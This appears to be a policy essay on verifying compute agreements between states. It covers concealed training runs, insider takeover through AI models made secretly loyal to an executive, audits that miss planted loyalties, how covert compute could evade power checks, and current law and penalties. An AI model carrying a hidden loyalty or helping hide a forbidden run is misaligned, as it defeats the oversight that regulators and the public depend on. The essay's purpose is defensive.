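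They describe how a chief executive might carry out an insider takeover. He first replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has these systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to its successor. Eventually the army buys drones and software that run on these models. In their fictional illustration, the plotter runs a government project that has centralised American AI development and compute, so a state programme becomes an insider takeover without anyone outside noticing.

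Exclusive access to powerful AI is of little use without chips to run it. Davidson and colleagues imagine a leading project running millions of copies of its AI at once, and whoever allocates the project's chips would decide whose orders those copies carry out.

Automation would also leave fewer people to report the plot. If five people knew of it and each had a 1% chance of reporting it per year, as assumed earlier, the chance of a report within a year would be only about 5%.

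Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes that researchers trained to secretly favour one party. Auditors who could only question the models rarely detected the loyalty, though they did better once they knew whom it served. Checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples. Auditors would therefore be more effective inside the company, where they could check the data, but an executive who controls the data can also control what they see. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could keep such a loyalty hidden in a frontier model through years of use.

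Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that leaders who fear a coup may install their own allies to supervise the AI companies, which would make a coup by their own side easier. Commenters agreed that spreading power widely is safer than trusting allies, who may turn traitor, but one doubted that all leaders understand this. The objection is serious for a compute agreement because a supervisor appointed by the government is no protection against secret orders from that government.

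The other objection was that a human seizure of power might be much less bad than an AI takeover, and might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build AI. Davidson and colleagues reply that a plotter would have to hand enormous power to AI systems when few humans would help control them, which would make an AI takeover easier. They also argue that many safeguards, such as audits for hidden loyalties and security against insiders, reduce both dangers. They accept that some safeguards could reduce one danger and increase the other.

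The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Without such AI, an insider takeover would amount to misuse of company property, though it would still violate the agreement if the insiders trained a forbidden model.

### What each tool would reveal

The table compares the main sources of evidence about a developer that owns or rents declared chips.

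| Tool | Concealed run | Insider takeover | Secret state direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's compute reports | Only if someone checks them | Yes, if the insiders can't alter them | Not if only that state receives them |
| Cloud provider's logs | Yes, for rented chips | Yes, if the use looks unusual | Only if the provider may tell outsiders |
| Approval by several people | Not if all of them answer to management | Yes, unless the insiders bypass it | Only if an approver can refuse and speak out |
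| Annual outside audit | Possibly, months later | Possibly, months later | Unlikely |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably, if they can see every cluster | Probably, if they can see every cluster | Only if they may report abroad |
| Whistleblowing | Probably, since many people know | Less likely, since few know | Only through a channel the state can't close |

Developers could prepare compute reports with little effort. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), companies probably already track their compute carefully, because chips are expensive and a large training run takes months of planning. The paper proposes dividing the total among training, experiments, internal use of AI and service to customers. The main difficulty is sorting jobs into these categories. A sudden shift of compute from customers to internal use would give a regulator a reason to ask questions. Publishing the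 figures could intensify competition, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers give them to regulators in confidence, or to third parties who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

A dishonest developer would report false figures, and an electricity meter is a poor check on them. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation could escape notice in a data centre's power readings. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the declared machine's capacity, so the readings placed no effective limit on hidden work. An operator who disguised hidden work so that it used the expected amount of energy could conceal at least 41%. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the most restrictive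 case.

Even 5.9% is a lot for a large developer. If the same shares held for a million H100s, a developer could hide the work of 59,000 of them from the strictest check, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 49 days. If inspectors had only the power readings, it could hide the work of 410,000 chips and pass 10^27 FLOP in about 71 days. Power readings are therefore useful only alongside job records that inspectors can test.

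For rented chips, the cloud provider holds a second set of records. Avellar proposes that providers multiply each customer's number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they ran, then compare the total with the hours billed. A customer that used 2,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation would have done about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Providers would report only twice a year, which is too slow to catch a month-long run. A customer could also split a run among three providers. If each recorded 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would exceed 10^25 but no single provider would see that, so somebody has to add up the reports. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep these records.

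Requiring several people to approve large runs works best against insiders. The software that assigns jobs to chips would not start a large run until, for example, the head of research, the security chief and someone appointed by the board had all signed. It would have to count all the work done on a model, or insiders could avoid this check by splitting the run into small jobs. Administrators who can bypass the software remain a danger, so a copy of its records should go automatically to someone outside their control. The signatures prove little if the chief executive can dismiss everyone who signs.

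### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor can check whether a company's account of its activities is consistent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that evidence of how a company used its computing power can help rule out unaudited models, or at least put an upper bound on their size. It describes cryptographic proofs of what a training run did as promising but still at the research stage.

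Embedded evaluators go further because they work inside the company with access like its employees'. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 one person from METR, the research organisation that later examined the Hugging Face intrusion, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The later investigation at OpenAI lasted six days on site. The evaluators there could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

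Neither team was looking for hidden training runs, and they would have been unlikely to find one in six days without direct access to infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a rule that the developer may remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. They suggest the same evaluators could later check whether companies keep promises to limit the pace of development. Evaluators would need access to every cluster's job records and the right to arrive unannounced to do this.

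Evaluators' duty to report what they find matters as much as their access. They may learn trade secrets, and a developer may fear lawsuits over their findings, so contracts usually limit what they can reveal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October Reuters report of an industry dispute over how much of such reviews should become public. If evaluators may report a forbidden run only to the company's board, they will help against insiders but not against a board that approved the run.

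### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to disclose compute. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP in training, or once it knows the model will. The company's technical documents must state the computing resources and time used for training, and the Commission's AI Office can demand these documents. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, order a company to withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines, including for misleading answers. A fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

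The Act doesn't require a company to account for all its chips. Its duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. It exempts research before release and AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer could argue that a model it trained only for its own researchers was never on the market, so it had nothing to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not require developers to disclose how much compute they have or how they use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*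 adds that the state does not receive the data behind the summaries, and that the law provides no independent way to verify them. The law protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, so a data-centre technician who reports an unusual computing job may have to rely on general employment law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, in its amended form, closely follows California's law. Neither it nor Illinois's SB 315 appears to add a duty to disclose compute. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), the Illinois law requires developers to send risk summaries about internal use to the state's emergency agency and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is at risk. A secret training run that hurts nobody would probably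 not count as an incident.

Illinois does require annual audits by independent third parties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws do not. The audits begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check compliance with the law's requirements, so they need not look for undeclared training unless the developer's framework addresses it.

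SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that private bodies recognised by the state certify developers that chose to take part. Early versions offered those developers some protection from lawsuits. The bill does not appear to have become law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from July 2026, has "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting" in its full name. According to The Cairo Review, a 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of powerful models to share information about safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

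### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the text at length. The accord commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

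The accord is voluntary and does not cover compute, training runs or who may command the chips. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may carry out the assessments or what makes them independent. An auditor could examine controls it designed itself, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the omission is plain from the text. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, similarly notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

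The accord adds little protection against a concealed run unless the company chooses to let its auditor see all its computing work. It could help more against insiders, because the board committee receives reports that don't have to pass through the chief executive. It would do nothing to deter a government that secretly directed a developer. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" is to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by early February 2027.

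### When a fine is only a cost

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, so the EU's maximum fine is $1.8 billion. If the developer can keep its secret model after paying, the fine can't deter it from pursuing a lead worth more than $1.8 billion, even if discovery is certain. The basic condition given earlier, q × r > G/(G + S), assumes that the response also takes away the gain. So an authority would also have to make the developer delete the model. The EU can order a model off the European market, but the developer could still use it for its own research elsewhere.

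The table shows the lowest combined probability of detection and response that would deter such a developer. It assumes that losing half its chips for a year would cost the developer $30 billion and losing its operating licence for a year would cost it $60 billion.

| Penalty | Lead worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1.8 billion, model kept | 56% | impossible | impossible |
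| Fine of $1.8 billion, model deleted | 36% | 85% | 98% |
| Half the chips for a year, model deleted | 3% | 25% | 77% |
| Licence for a year, model deleted | 2% | 14% | 63% |

If the company expects the lead to be worth $10 billion, the fine deters it only if detection is nearly certain, while the threat of losing chips or a licence deters it even if the odds of detection are fairly modest. If it expects the lead to be worth $1 trillion, even losing its licence for a year deters it only if the chance of detection is at least 94%. The EU's minimum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and is severe for a small start-up. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about nine minutes of this developer's revenue.

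These costs are rough estimates, since a suspended company saves on electricity but may lose customers permanently. The government is also less likely to impose a harsh penalty, because hospitals, banks and the army may depend on the company's models. Still, if inspectors detect 60% of violations in time, suspension deters the $10 billion violation as long as the government imposes it in at least about a quarter of the cases detected in time. Fining the company and deleting the model does not deter the violation, even if the government does both every time.

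A government can withdraw a licence only if developers need one. According to The Cairo Review, the executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and offered developers a voluntary 30-day process for showing models to the government before release. Even without licensing, cloud companies could stop renting chips to the violator and Nvidia could stop selling it any, but neither step would disable chips the violator already owns. These steps would also hurt Google less than most developers, because Google designs its own chips.

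Penalties on people work differently from penalties on companies. An owner with a tenth of the shares bears a tenth of any fine but also gets a tenth of the profit, so the fine deters him no more than it deters the company. But he would have to serve all of his own prison sentence. The engineers have even more reason to refuse to take part, since they risk prison for a project that may bring them only their usual salary. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that insiders who sabotage models may already face prosecution under espionage laws and civil suits, but those laws would not obviously apply to staff who carry out their own company's secret run.

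The threat of prison can also keep people quiet once they have taken part. Competition authorities deal with this by offering immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. A law on forbidden training could offer both immunity and a reward to the first employee who reports a run, so that everyone involved would have to worry that someone else might report first.

### The home state as police and accomplice

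The state where a developer is based can act much faster than any treaty body. It can search offices within hours, compel witnesses to testify and seize servers without another government's consent. But it may not want to. The American government, for example, increasingly relies on its leading developers. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and that Trump was interested in public ownership stakes in leading developers. If the government held a stake in a developer that violated the agreement, it would profit from the violation.

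Beijing has more ways to make its developers obey, but it also needs them to keep their best researchers and compete abroad, so it has reason not to punish them too harshly. In both countries, the more the state controls a developer, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether the developer concealed a run on its own or the state secretly directed it.

Volkswagen is a precedent for a company deceiving its inspectors. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Researchers at an American university found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. American rather than German regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. The German state of Lower Saxony owned a fifth of the company's voting shares, though that doesn't prove the state knew. The scheme cost Volkswagen more than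 €30 billion, about 15% of its 2014 revenue, and two employees went to prison in the United States. A penalty capped at 3% of that revenue would have been at most about €6 billion.

American regulators could punish Volkswagen because it sold cars in their country. Other parties to a compute agreement might have similar leverage over a developer that wants to sell to their citizens, but none over a developer that trains a model only for its own government.

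### What other parties could ask for

An agreement could begin by requiring each state to outlaw undeclared training, with penalties for individuals. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to outlaw forbidden activities by people and companies on their territory, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants. But the 1998 American law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, so an agreement on compute should specify which of its requirements national laws may not weaken.

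States could also have to let the treaty body receive copies of developers' compute reports, cloud providers' logs and chip makers' sales records directly from the companies. A government that wanted to hide a run would then have to get several firms to give matching false accounts. Cloud providers may also notice things that the state does not. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted American officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Under an agreement, a provider would need legal permission to alert foreign inspectors too.

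Whistleblowers need the same protection. A state could allow named employees at each developer to contact the treaty body without going through the government, and other members could promise them asylum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that such programmes stay confidential and cover only narrowly defined violations, which might make them easier for a government to accept. A state directing a secret run could still threaten a whistleblower's relatives.

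The other parties could test a state's oversight rather than rely on its assurances. Suppose they agree to let the treaty body run 20 harmless training jobs at developers over several years, disguised as ordinary customer work, without telling national auditors when. If the auditors find 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The tests would replace a guess about q with a measured estimate, but only for methods of concealment that the testers had thought of.

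Classified work is the hardest to check, because a state will not let foreigners rerun its military jobs. If inspectors could only read a classified cluster's power meter, the operator could disguise 41% of its computing, according to Kimpson and colleagues. With 100,000 H100s, that would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 71 days. The parties could instead limit the size of classified clusters, which would work regardless of what the chips are doing. They would have to limit each cluster to about 790 H100s to prevent it from completing 10^25 FLOP within a year.
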